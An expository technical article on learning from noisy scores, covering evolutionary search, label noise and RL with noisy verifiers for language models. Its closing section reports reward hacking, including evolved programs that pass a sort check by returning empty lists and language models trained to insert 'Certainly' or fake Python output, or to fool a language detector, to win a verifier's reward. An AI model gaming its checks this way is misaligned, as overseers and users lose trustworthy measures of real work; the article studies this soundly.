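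A ten-bit example shows how averaging over noise can favor the wrong string. The best string, ten ones, scores 0 if noise flips its first bit, 1 if noise flips its second, and so on up to 9, so its average score is 4.5. The string 1111111110 gets the same scores for the first nine flips but scores 10 when noise flips its last bit, so its average is higher, at 4.6. With a very large sample, a search reliably detects this difference and rejects the best string. A moderate sample is accurate enough to guide the climb but still leaves the best string a reasonable chance of being selected.

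Averaging removes random scatter, but it can't help if the noise has also shifted the average in favour of the wrong candidate. Even a polynomial running time can be impractical, since for a hundred bits the sample size that works is over 100 million readings per score.

In the 2018 paper, the researchers also construct problems on which no fixed sample size works but a population does. On another problem, populations fail too, but the researchers prove that adaptive sampling works. This method takes a few readings of each candidate, then takes more only while the difference between the candidates is unclear.

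### Keeping the old score

Most of this theory assumes that the algorithm measures the parent again at every comparison, because researchers feared the stored lucky score. Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied an algorithm that measures each string once and keeps the result. For LeadingOnes with one-bit noise at rate q and mutations that flip one bit, they proved that the average number of steps is at most about

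(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)²

If half of all readings are wrong, the search time is 6n², compared with n² without noise. If the parent is measured again, the same amount of noise makes the time exponential.

Antipov and Doerr also ran experiments on strings of up to 512 bits. At the highest level, noise flipped an average of one bit per reading. The version that kept old scores found the best string within 100n² steps in every run but one, which took about 1.4 times that many. For the version that took fresh measurements, the best strings found at 512 bits averaged less than a tenth of the maximum score.

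A lucky score does little harm here because the algorithm can easily produce a string that earns it. Suppose the string 1110111000, which has a true score of 3, is scored 7 because noise flipped its fourth bit. An offspring that really has that bit flipped has a true score of 7, so it can replace the parent. This flip takes about as long to occur as an ordinary step of the climb. Measuring the parent again, however, may give a score that is far too low, and then many kinds of damaged offspring can replace it.

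This result doesn't contradict the danger of storing 0.75 for a candidate worth 0.50, because the two cases involve different kinds of noise. One-bit noise changes the string before scoring it, so every reading is the true score of some very similar string and can't exceed the highest possible score. Noise added to the score itself can push a reading above that limit. On a hundred-bit OneMax problem with σ = 5, an algorithm might store a reading of 106, although the highest true score is 100. A string with 91 ones would then reach 106 only about once in 740 readings. For noise that can flip several bits at once, Antipov and Doerr's proof also requires the noise to be weaker than the mutations, so that the algorithm corrects mistakes faster than it makes new ones. In their experiments, however, the algorithm succeeded even when the noise was as strong as the mutations.

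Stored scores did fail in an earlier analysis with additive noise. Sudholt and Thyssen studied an ant-colony algorithm, which builds paths at random and favours the connections used by good ones, on a shortest-path problem with random traffic delays. According to Sudholt, the noise can make this search risk-seeking and lead it to a worse route, after which it takes exponential time to find the best one. An unreliable route can get the best score so far on a lucky run, and it keeps that score unless the algorithm measures it again. Doerr, Hota and Kötzing showed that measuring the route again avoids the problem.

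A designer choosing between the two policies should therefore ask whether any nearby candidate's true score could match a lucky one. Antipov and Doerr proved their result only for LeadingOnes, but they expect it to hold more widely. They call it the first such analysis of a single-objective problem, but Qian and colleagues had already proved something similar for OneMax in 2013. With stored scores, the algorithm's running time on OneMax stays polynomial unless almost every reading is wrong.

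### Populations and genetic drift

A larger population can also cope with one-bit noise. Qian and colleagues cite a proof that a population whose size grows only like log n can solve OneMax in polynomial time even if noise affects every reading. But a population is not always enough when noise is added to the score. They also cite Friedrich and others, who studied OneMax under bell-curve noise of variance n³ or more. An algorithm that keeps a population and repeatedly drops the string with the lowest reading then needs more than polynomial time, while the compact genetic algorithm needs only polynomial time with high probability.

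The compact genetic algorithm replaces the population with a list of probabilities, one for each bit, all starting at ½. At each step, it draws two random strings from these probabilities and measures both. Wherever the strings differ, it moves that bit's probability by 1/K towards the winner's value. K acts as a population size, because replacing one string in a population of K changes a bit's frequency by 1/K.

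With a hundred bits and σ = 10, noise and the other bits decide most contests. At the start, when the two strings differ at a given position, the one with a 1 there wins about 52.5% of the time. Each probability therefore takes a random walk that leans slightly towards 1 and stops for good when it reaches 0 or 1. If that chance stayed at 52.5%, a bit would end at the wrong value about 27% of the time with K = 20, but only 0.6% of the time with K = 100. Smaller steps spread each decision over more comparisons, so a lucky result counts for less, but the search takes longer.

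Even without bias, such a random walk eventually reaches one end. Biologists call this genetic drift when it happens in an ordinary population. Suppose half the strings in a population of 50 have a 1 at a position that doesn't affect the score. Choosing parents at random changes that share by about 7 percentage points per generation. After about 69 generations on average, every string has the same value there, and only mutation can restore the other value.

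Noise lets this happen to useful bits too, because it weakens the link between a bit and the number of offspring its string produces. A small population may then lose the better version of a bit before selection can spread it. A larger population slows drift, which gives even weak selection more time to act. Hitchhiking is a separate problem, in which a bad bit spreads because it is in a successful string.

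### Averaging the scores instead of picking a winner

Evolution strategies, in the form that researchers now use to train neural networks, don't have to decide which candidates survive. The search keeps one list of settings x and creates N candidates x + hεᵢ, where each εᵢ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve and h sets the size of the changes. It measures a score Rᵢ for each candidate, and uses the average score R̄ to estimate the slope:

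ĝ = (1 / (Nh)) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)εᵢ

It then moves x a small step along ĝ. If h is small, ĝ recovers the slope on average, for the same reason that Minsky's jittering units can recover theirs. More precisely, the average of ĝ is (N − 1)/N times the slope of a blurred score, which is the score averaged over random changes of size h around x.

Measurement errors are independent of the random numbers εᵢ, so on average they add nothing to the estimate, but they leave a scatter of about σ/(h√N) in the slope for each setting. If h and σ are both 0.1, a hundred candidates leave a scatter of 0.1. A larger h reduces this scatter but blurs the score over a wider region. A lucky reading still pushes x the wrong way, but only as one term in an average, and the search doesn't keep it as a score that later candidates must beat. Policy-gradient training has a similar form, with sampled answers in place of sampled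 settings.

Qiu and colleagues used this kind of estimate in 2025 to train language models with thirty noisy copies per step. Each copy's score is also noisy, because the copy can answer only a limited number of questions. If each copy answered 200 questions and got about half of them right, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring of thirty equally good copies would then score about 7 points above its true accuracy. Giving every copy the same questions would remove the part of this spread caused by some copies getting easier questions.

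Lucky scores may partly explain why Dailey and colleagues got better results from the weighted average than from the best copy alone. But picking one copy also discards information about the slope from the other twenty-nine, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from luck.

### When noise helps

Noise can also free a climber from a false peak. Sudholt shows this on Hurdle, a problem in which the best string is all ones, with false peaks at regular intervals on the way. If the interval is 14, a string with 28 zeros scores −2. Changing one zero to a one lowers the score to −2.93. Changing more zeros then raises it gradually, until it jumps to −1 at 14 zeros. A climber that flips one bit at a time and uses exact scores stays at 28 zeros forever.

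One wrong reading can get the climber past the drop. If noise makes the parent appear to have 27 zeros, an offspring that really has 27 can replace it. On a hundred-bit string, about a quarter of the next flips lead to 26 zeros and the rest lead back to the peak, so the climber usually needs several attempts. In Sudholt's experiments, the climber solved the problem efficiently at noise rates between about 0.1% and 6%, but the running time rose sharply at 12.5%.

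The extra offspring that protected progress on LeadingOnes did harm here. With eight offspring per generation, nearly all runs failed over the same range of noise, presumably because correctly measured copies of the parent kept the search on the false peak. The benefit of noise also depended on the mutations. When Sudholt reduced the interval to 6, the one-bit climber still succeeded at suitable noise levels. The (1+1) algorithm, which can flip several bits at once, failed in all but one run because it could too easily jump back to the peak it had just left.

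Qian and colleagues proved in 2013 that certain kinds of noise also shorten the search on a trap function, although noise always lengthens it on OneMax. They suggest that noise needs attention only on problems of moderate difficulty or less. But a shorter search on a trap can still be impractically long. Without noise, the (1+1) algorithm's expected time on their trap grows like nⁿ, which is about 10²⁶ for twenty bits, while random guessing needs about a million tries.

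Sudholt adds that noise cannot improve an algorithm that is already the best possible for a problem, since the algorithm could simulate the noise itself. Simulated annealing applies this idea by deliberately accepting a worse candidate sometimes, and less often as the search goes on. It can therefore leave a false peak even when its scores are reliable.

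## How much random error can a neural network's training signal carry?

In gradient training, each noisy reading moves the weights only a little, and later readings can move them back, so errors that favour no particular direction largely cancel. But a genetic algorithm can lose a good string by discarding it after one inaccurate reading.

### Why small steps average out errors

Suppose the true slope for one weight is g, and each step's estimate of it includes an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After T steps of size η, the slope has moved the weight by ηgT, and the errors have moved it by about ησ√T in a random direction. The movement from the slope is (g/σ)√T times as large as the movement from the errors. This ratio reaches 3 after 900 steps if σ is ten times g, and after 3,600 steps if σ is twenty times g.

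This assumes a constant slope. Near a minimum the slope shrinks to zero but the errors don't, so the weight never quite settles. If the loss is ½w² and σ is 1, the weight eventually fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of about √(η/2). That is 0.22 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.022 for a step size of 0.001. The smaller step is ten times as precise but takes a hundred times as long to get there, so people training networks usually start with large steps and shrink them later.

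Smaller steps don't help if the errors have a nonzero mean b. The weight then moves toward w = −b, where the slope and the average error cancel.

### Learning from wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The networks still recognised more than 90% of new digits, even though neural networks can learn wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that image networks can memorise 50,000 random labels.

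Counting the labels shows how both results can hold. For every correctly labelled 7, the hundred random labels on other 7s include about ten 7s and ten of each other digit, so the label 7 appears about 11 times and every other label about 10 times. A network that predicts the most common label will be right if it has enough examples to detect the lead. It takes about 19,000 labels for the lead to reach three times its standard deviation. When all the labels are random, no digit leads, and the network can lower the loss only by memorising.

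Networks also tend to learn shared patterns first. Thousands of correctly labelled 7s push the weights in similar directions, while a wrong label on one image requires a change specific to that image. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods that rely on this order by favouring the examples a network fits most easily.

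### When the verifier makes random mistakes

When RLVR trains a language model on a verifier's marks, the verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such mistakes only slow training down or can change where it ends up. In their model the direction depends on one number, Youden's index:

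J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose the verifier randomly accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A right answer then receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, so J, the difference in expected reward, is 0.5.

If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the average reward q is 0.8 − Jp. With p = 0.6, q is 0.5. On average, right answers earn Jp = 0.3 more than q, and wrong answers earn J(1 − p) = 0.2 less. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 here. The average advantages are therefore +0.6 and −0.4, a gap of J/σ(p) = 1.

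To turn this gap into a speed, Rad and colleagues first treat the model as a choice between one right and one wrong answer, controlled by a single adjustable number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A wrong answer with advantage A moves z by A(1 − p), and a right answer with advantage A moves it by −Ap. Wrong answers turn up a fraction p of the time and right ones a fraction 1 − p, so the average push on z is −p(1 − p)J/σ(p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate η, this gives

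dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

As long as the model gives both kinds of answer, everything on the right except J has a fixed sign, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and take over if J is negative. At J = 0, p does not change on average. It moves only by chance, depending on which answers training samples, much like genetic drift in a small population.

The verifier therefore doesn't have to be right most of the time. One that accepts 10% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones still pushes the model in the right direction, though slowly.

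### The link to natural selection

Biologists describe natural selection with the replicator equation. If pᵢ is the share of type i in a population, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the population's average fitness, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

If answers are only right or wrong and advantage is used as fitness, the replicator equation gives −p(1 − p)J/σ(p) as the rate of change in the share of wrong answers. The training equation has an extra factor of p(1 − p). Rad and colleagues show that this factor appears because GRPO takes an ordinary gradient step on the numbers that determine the probabilities. If each step also carries a penalty for moving far from the current probabilities, small steps follow the replicator equation.

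The difference matters when a problem has several correct methods. Under the replicator equation, two methods with equal fitness stay in the same ratio. Under GRPO, the more common one grows and the other shrinks, even though the verifier scores them the same way. Suppose 60% of the right answers use one method and 40% use another. A method grows if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares, 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the first method grows and eventually replaces the second. Wrong answers, by contrast, spread out more evenly among themselves as long as J is positive.

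### How much slower does learning get?

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ(p) is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the noisy speed by the perfect one gives

speed ratio = J√(p(1 − p)) / σ(p)

*Rate or Fate?* gives this ratio as proportional to 1/J, which would mean that training is faster with a worse verifier. The printed formula is evidently inverted, because according to the text next to it, training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

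Even the estimate that training takes twice as long is right only part of the time. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 25% of right answers and wrongly accepts 25% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.5. When half the model's answers are wrong, it learns at half the speed it would with a perfect verifier. When 90% are wrong, it learns at about a third of that speed, and when only 1% are wrong, at about a ninth. Reducing the wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% takes about 18 times as long as with a perfect verifier.

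The last stretch is so slow because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. With a perfect verifier, nearly all answers to a nearly solved problem get the same reward, so the spread is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep the spread large, so the division no longer magnifies those mistakes.

### Random flips on single answers

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against unit tests and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. They used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the model from drifting from its original version. After 1,410 steps, they measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The original model solved about 12.8%.

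| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction changes at J = 0, as the theory predicts. A verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

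The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives did more harm than false negatives. The speed ratio explains this better than the formulas for late training that Rad and colleagues link it to, because this model was still at an early stage. When 87% of answers are wrong, the verifier with only false negatives should allow 52% of full speed, and the one with only false positives 23%, because its false positives far outnumber the real successes. The late-training formulas favour the verifier that did worse, since they predict that the share of wrong answers eventually falls like 1/t² if there are no false negatives and only like 1/t if there are some.

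The formula isn't a precise forecast, though. At the same point, it also gives 52% for the J = 0.7 verifier, which produced a much larger gain. One reason may be that the 87% is an average over easy and hard problems, while the formula describes a single problem.

The results don't establish that noise affects only the rate of learning and not its "fate". No noisy run reached the clean run's 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would do.

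Their equations also show that the claim fails if the trainer uses a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, and training stops improving the model when this pull balances the reward. With a noisier reward, that balance occurs at a lower accuracy. Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time and the penalty's coefficient is a tenth of the learning rate. In the two-answer version of the equation, a perfect verifier brings the model to 87% right, while a verifier with 25% errors of each kind brings it only to 69%, however long training lasts.

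This probably explains an apparent disagreement with *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse final policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, its experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The experiments also left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the set-up may have caused part of the drop.

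### Random flips on whole questions

Lv and others (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of training questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned a reward and every right answer earned nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when no questions were flipped.

J averaged 0.2 because it was +1 on 60% of the questions and −1 on the rest. If the model had learned each question separately, it would have learned wrong answers to the flipped ones, but it uses one set of weights for all the questions. Sound methods help on many of the correctly marked questions, while the answers rewarded on flipped questions can be wrong in many unrelated ways, so the updates from flipped questions probably cancel each other out more. The starting score of 4.82% is also suspiciously low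 for this model, so part of the rise may have come from learning the answer format the checker expected.

With 50% of questions flipped, average J was zero and the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts. That result also suggests that the gain at 40% came from the rewards. But a Llama model with eight billion parameters collapsed when only 30% of questions were flipped, although average J was 0.4. The theory can't explain this collapse because the only property of a model it includes is how often the model gives each answer.

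Flipping all the answers to a question together can do less harm than flipping answers individually. In a study by Plesner and others that Gupta and Joshi cover, flipping all the answers for up to 15% of questions kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Judging by J alone, we would expect the opposite, since J is 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

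Unanimous groups are a likely reason. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them identical, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. But if each reward has its own 10% chance of flipping, at least one flips in 57% of such groups. When exactly one does, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65 even though it is as wrong as the others. These false advantages don't push training in a consistent direction, but they add a lot of noise from questions that should have contributed nothing.

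### When the answer key is wrong

In practice, when the training signal is wrong for a whole question, the answer key is usually wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips model these errors poorly, because an ordinary rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time. An earlier study, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and others, 2025), had reported that a model trained only on incorrect keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. But when Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly incorrect keys, 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another form.

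Zhu and Kang cleaned the dataset using two strong language models and their own inspection. This removed 16.4% of it and left 12,769 problems with incorrect answer keys, each a wrong answer produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. Trained on these keys, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and about 10 points lower on AIME, a harder competition. It did no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box.

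Damage increased steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and Zhu and Kang conclude that there is no safe level. The trend is stronger evidence for this than the result at 10%, since chance can easily produce a difference of 1.5 points on tests of this size.

This is consistent with the results with random flips. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the key is the common wrong answer, the checker accepts no right answers and 57% of wrong ones, so J is −0.57 for that question. The rewarded mistakes are also ones the model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang found that average rewards were 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because the model could match them so easily. Its answers also became shorter,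 falling on AIME from 1,343 tokens with correct keys to 932 with wrong ones.

A wrong answer key does less harm if the model never matches it, because every answer then scores zero and the question contributes nothing to training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such keys inactive, and call wrong keys that the model can match active. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 36.2% when 90% of the keys were inactive, but fell to 21.7% when 90% were active.

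Answer keys that rarely reward any answer can still harm a model if none of the keys are correct. When Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random whole number, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. Presumably the few rewarded answers matched their keys by chance, and nothing in the rest of the data corrected their effect.

### Rewards that contain no information

A verifier that assigns rewards by coin toss, regardless of the answer, has J = 0, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. But Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and others improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

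Shao and others attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose an update can raise that probability by at most 20%. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 never reaches the limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so training strengthens whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, that included reasoning in a style like computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.

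In the derivation by Rad and colleagues, clipping has only a second-order effect, which is negligible next to the main effect of the reward. But at J = 0 the main effect is zero, so only second-order effects remain. Their own J = 0 run, which used a different Qwen model and a different task, gained 0.6 points. The equation can therefore be right about the average effect of the reward and still fail to predict a large change in accuracy.

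A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

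Other researchers doubt that the clipping bias is large enough to matter, and report gains for strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. With less variety, a model gives its most common answer more often, which raises its accuracy if that answer is right and lowers it if not. This would favour strong models. The same paper notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so some of their gain may depend on how low the starting score was.

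*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 models on random rewards and found that the prompt also matters. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the results after 500 steps differed sharply between the two. In another, two starting models changed by different amounts even though they trained on the same answers and the same random rewards. The paper proposes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then happen to reinforce.

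These studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. For now, a Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that it learned anything from noisy rewards, unless the same model gains clearly less when trained on random rewards.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows how often the verifier errs, a formula can undo the average effect. Cai and colleagues call the simpler version backward correction. It replaces each reward r with

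(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the rates of false positives and false negatives, and the denominator is J. If these rates are 10% and 20%, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. But a small J makes the corrected rewards very large in both directions, which adds to the scatter.

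Forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by FNR (0.2 in this example) and the update from each rejected answer by FNR − 1 (−0.8). On average, right answers then get no push (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0), while wrong answers get a push of −0.7, which is −J. Making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely, so the model still moves in the right direction.

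In basic GRPO, backward correction would have no effect, because it only shifts and scales the rewards, and GRPO undoes both when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update. When errors are purely random, the uncorrected reward already favours right answers on average, so the correction presumably helps by changing the size of the updates, for example relative to the KL penalty.

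The researchers estimated the false-negative rate during training by using a small language model to recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. For four models, forward correction with this estimate raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the rule-based rewards alone. Using a language model as the only judge did worse than the rules for all four models.

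In another test, the simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. J was positive for both formats, yet without correction the model's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With backward correction it rose to 31.2%, and with forward correction to 31.9%. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn when the errors follow a pattern.

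*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports that its correction recovered the performance lost to artificial random reward flips, and that a small Llama model trained with it did even better than with clean rewards. But these methods work much less well when the answer keys are wrong. When Zhu and Kang made half the keys wrong, forward correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rate. Four other modified training methods did no better, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO with clean keys. A single error rate for the whole dataset can't fix this, because the reward favors correct answers on half the questions and wrong answers on the rest.

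### Repairing the labels during training

A trainer can instead try to find the wrong answer keys and replace them. Yang and colleagues noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer becomes correct more often, even on questions with wrong keys. They attribute this to the model using the same weights for every question, so that training on questions with correct keys also improves its answers to the rest. Later in training, the wrong keys limit the model's accuracy on the questions they belong to.

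Their method, Online Label Refinement, acts before this happens. After a few passes through the data, it replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and has ranked first in more of the earlier passes than any other. The most common answer was right for more than 90% of the questions that met both conditions. When half the keys were wrong, the method raised average maths accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% with inactive keys and from 35.5% to 41.9% with active ones. When 90% of the keys were wrong, the gains were only 1.2 and 3.4 points.

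Favouring examples with small losses, a standard method for image labels, reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% with active keys. In RLVR, a small loss often means only that all the answers in a group got the same mark, so the method selects questions the model can learn little from.

Like majority-vote training, Online Label Refinement can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Zhu and Kang instead had people check the training examples for a task in which a model turns questions in everyday language into database queries. They examined 600 examples from a widely used dataset and corrected 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the originals.

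## What happens when the learner can find a pattern in the errors?

Random errors slow a learner down, but they have no pattern for it to exploit. A systematic error depends on some property of the candidate, so a learner that happens to find this property can reproduce it and get an undeservedly high score every time. Researchers who evolved programs and circuits ran into such errors long before anyone trained a language model against a verifier.

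### Evolved exploits

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises in evolutionary search. One concerns GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and scored each repaired version by testing whether its output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

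In another account, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

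Both scores could have seemed accurate when checked beforehand on randomly chosen candidates, because few of those would return an empty list or overflow a number. But selection copies whatever scores well, so copies of a single candidate with an undeserved perfect score can soon fill the population.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a subtler case. He used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip so that they could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Each candidate ran on the real chip and heard five half-second bursts of each tone. Its score was the difference between its average output voltages:

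fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of 10 kHz readings) |

The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected for the measuring equipment, which read the two tones slightly differently (by about 0.7%, judging from the constants). Without the correction, a useless circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned a small score, and Thompson found that the search got stuck on such circuits.

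With the correction, the search took about 4,100 generations to produce a circuit that did the task perfectly. The circuit needed only 32 cells and had no clock. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly only over the 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the chip.

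Lehman and colleagues rightly count this circuit as a legitimate solution. The score accurately measured how the circuit performed on that part of the chip, in that room, but it didn't measure performance anywhere else, so this is a case of underspecification. The systematic error was the one Thompson removed, which gave a plain wire undeserved credit.

These accounts can't show how common exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions. But they think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

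### Why the error rate changes during training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a verifier's random errors occur at constant rates throughout training, while the rate of a systematic error can change as the model's answers change.

Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time, and two verifiers each accept every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The first accepts wrong answers at random. The second accepts a wrong answer only if it contains a certain phrase, which 5% of the wrong answers do. At the start, both verifiers have a J of 0.95.

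With the first verifier, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.05, whatever it contains, and a right one gets 1, so right answers take over. With the second, wrong answers that contain the phrase also get 1. At the start, these make up 4% of all answers and right answers make up 20%. Under the replicator equation, both groups grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio stays at one to five until no other answers are left. The model then gives a right answer 83% of the time, and all its wrong answers contain the phrase. The verifier now accepts every wrong answer, so J has fallen to zero, and learning stops because all answers get the same reward.

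A real network can do worse than this. It may learn to use the phrase much faster than it learns to answer correctly, because the same phrase works on every question, while a right answer takes different work each time.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues added such errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups. At each step, the models answered new questions four times each. The researchers then measured the share of correct attempts on 500 further questions, with 16 attempts at each.

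| What the verifier does wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
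| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind but eventually reaches about the same level as with a perfect verifier. They class all the random errors as delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when trained with a verifier that rejected half its right answers. Because the run had a fixed length, we can't tell whether OLMo would have caught up.

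Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, because the model can still earn rewards by giving right answers that lack the trigger (the property that sets off the error). In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if the model can't avoid the trigger, as when a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, it has no way to earn a reward there.

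Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all rewards were the same and the model had little left to learn from. Much of Qwen's rise from 20.6% to 64.3% with "Certainly" may reflect less random sampling rather than better arithmetic, since it already scored 53.3% before training when it sampled its answers less randomly.

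In a collapse, true accuracy falls. Rewarding "python" left both models far less accurate than before training. They wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. When rewarded for "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic.

The pattern held with three different random seeds, with two other training algorithms and, in shorter runs, with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all these experiments used one arithmetic task and errors the researchers designed.

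### Which triggers do harm

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is

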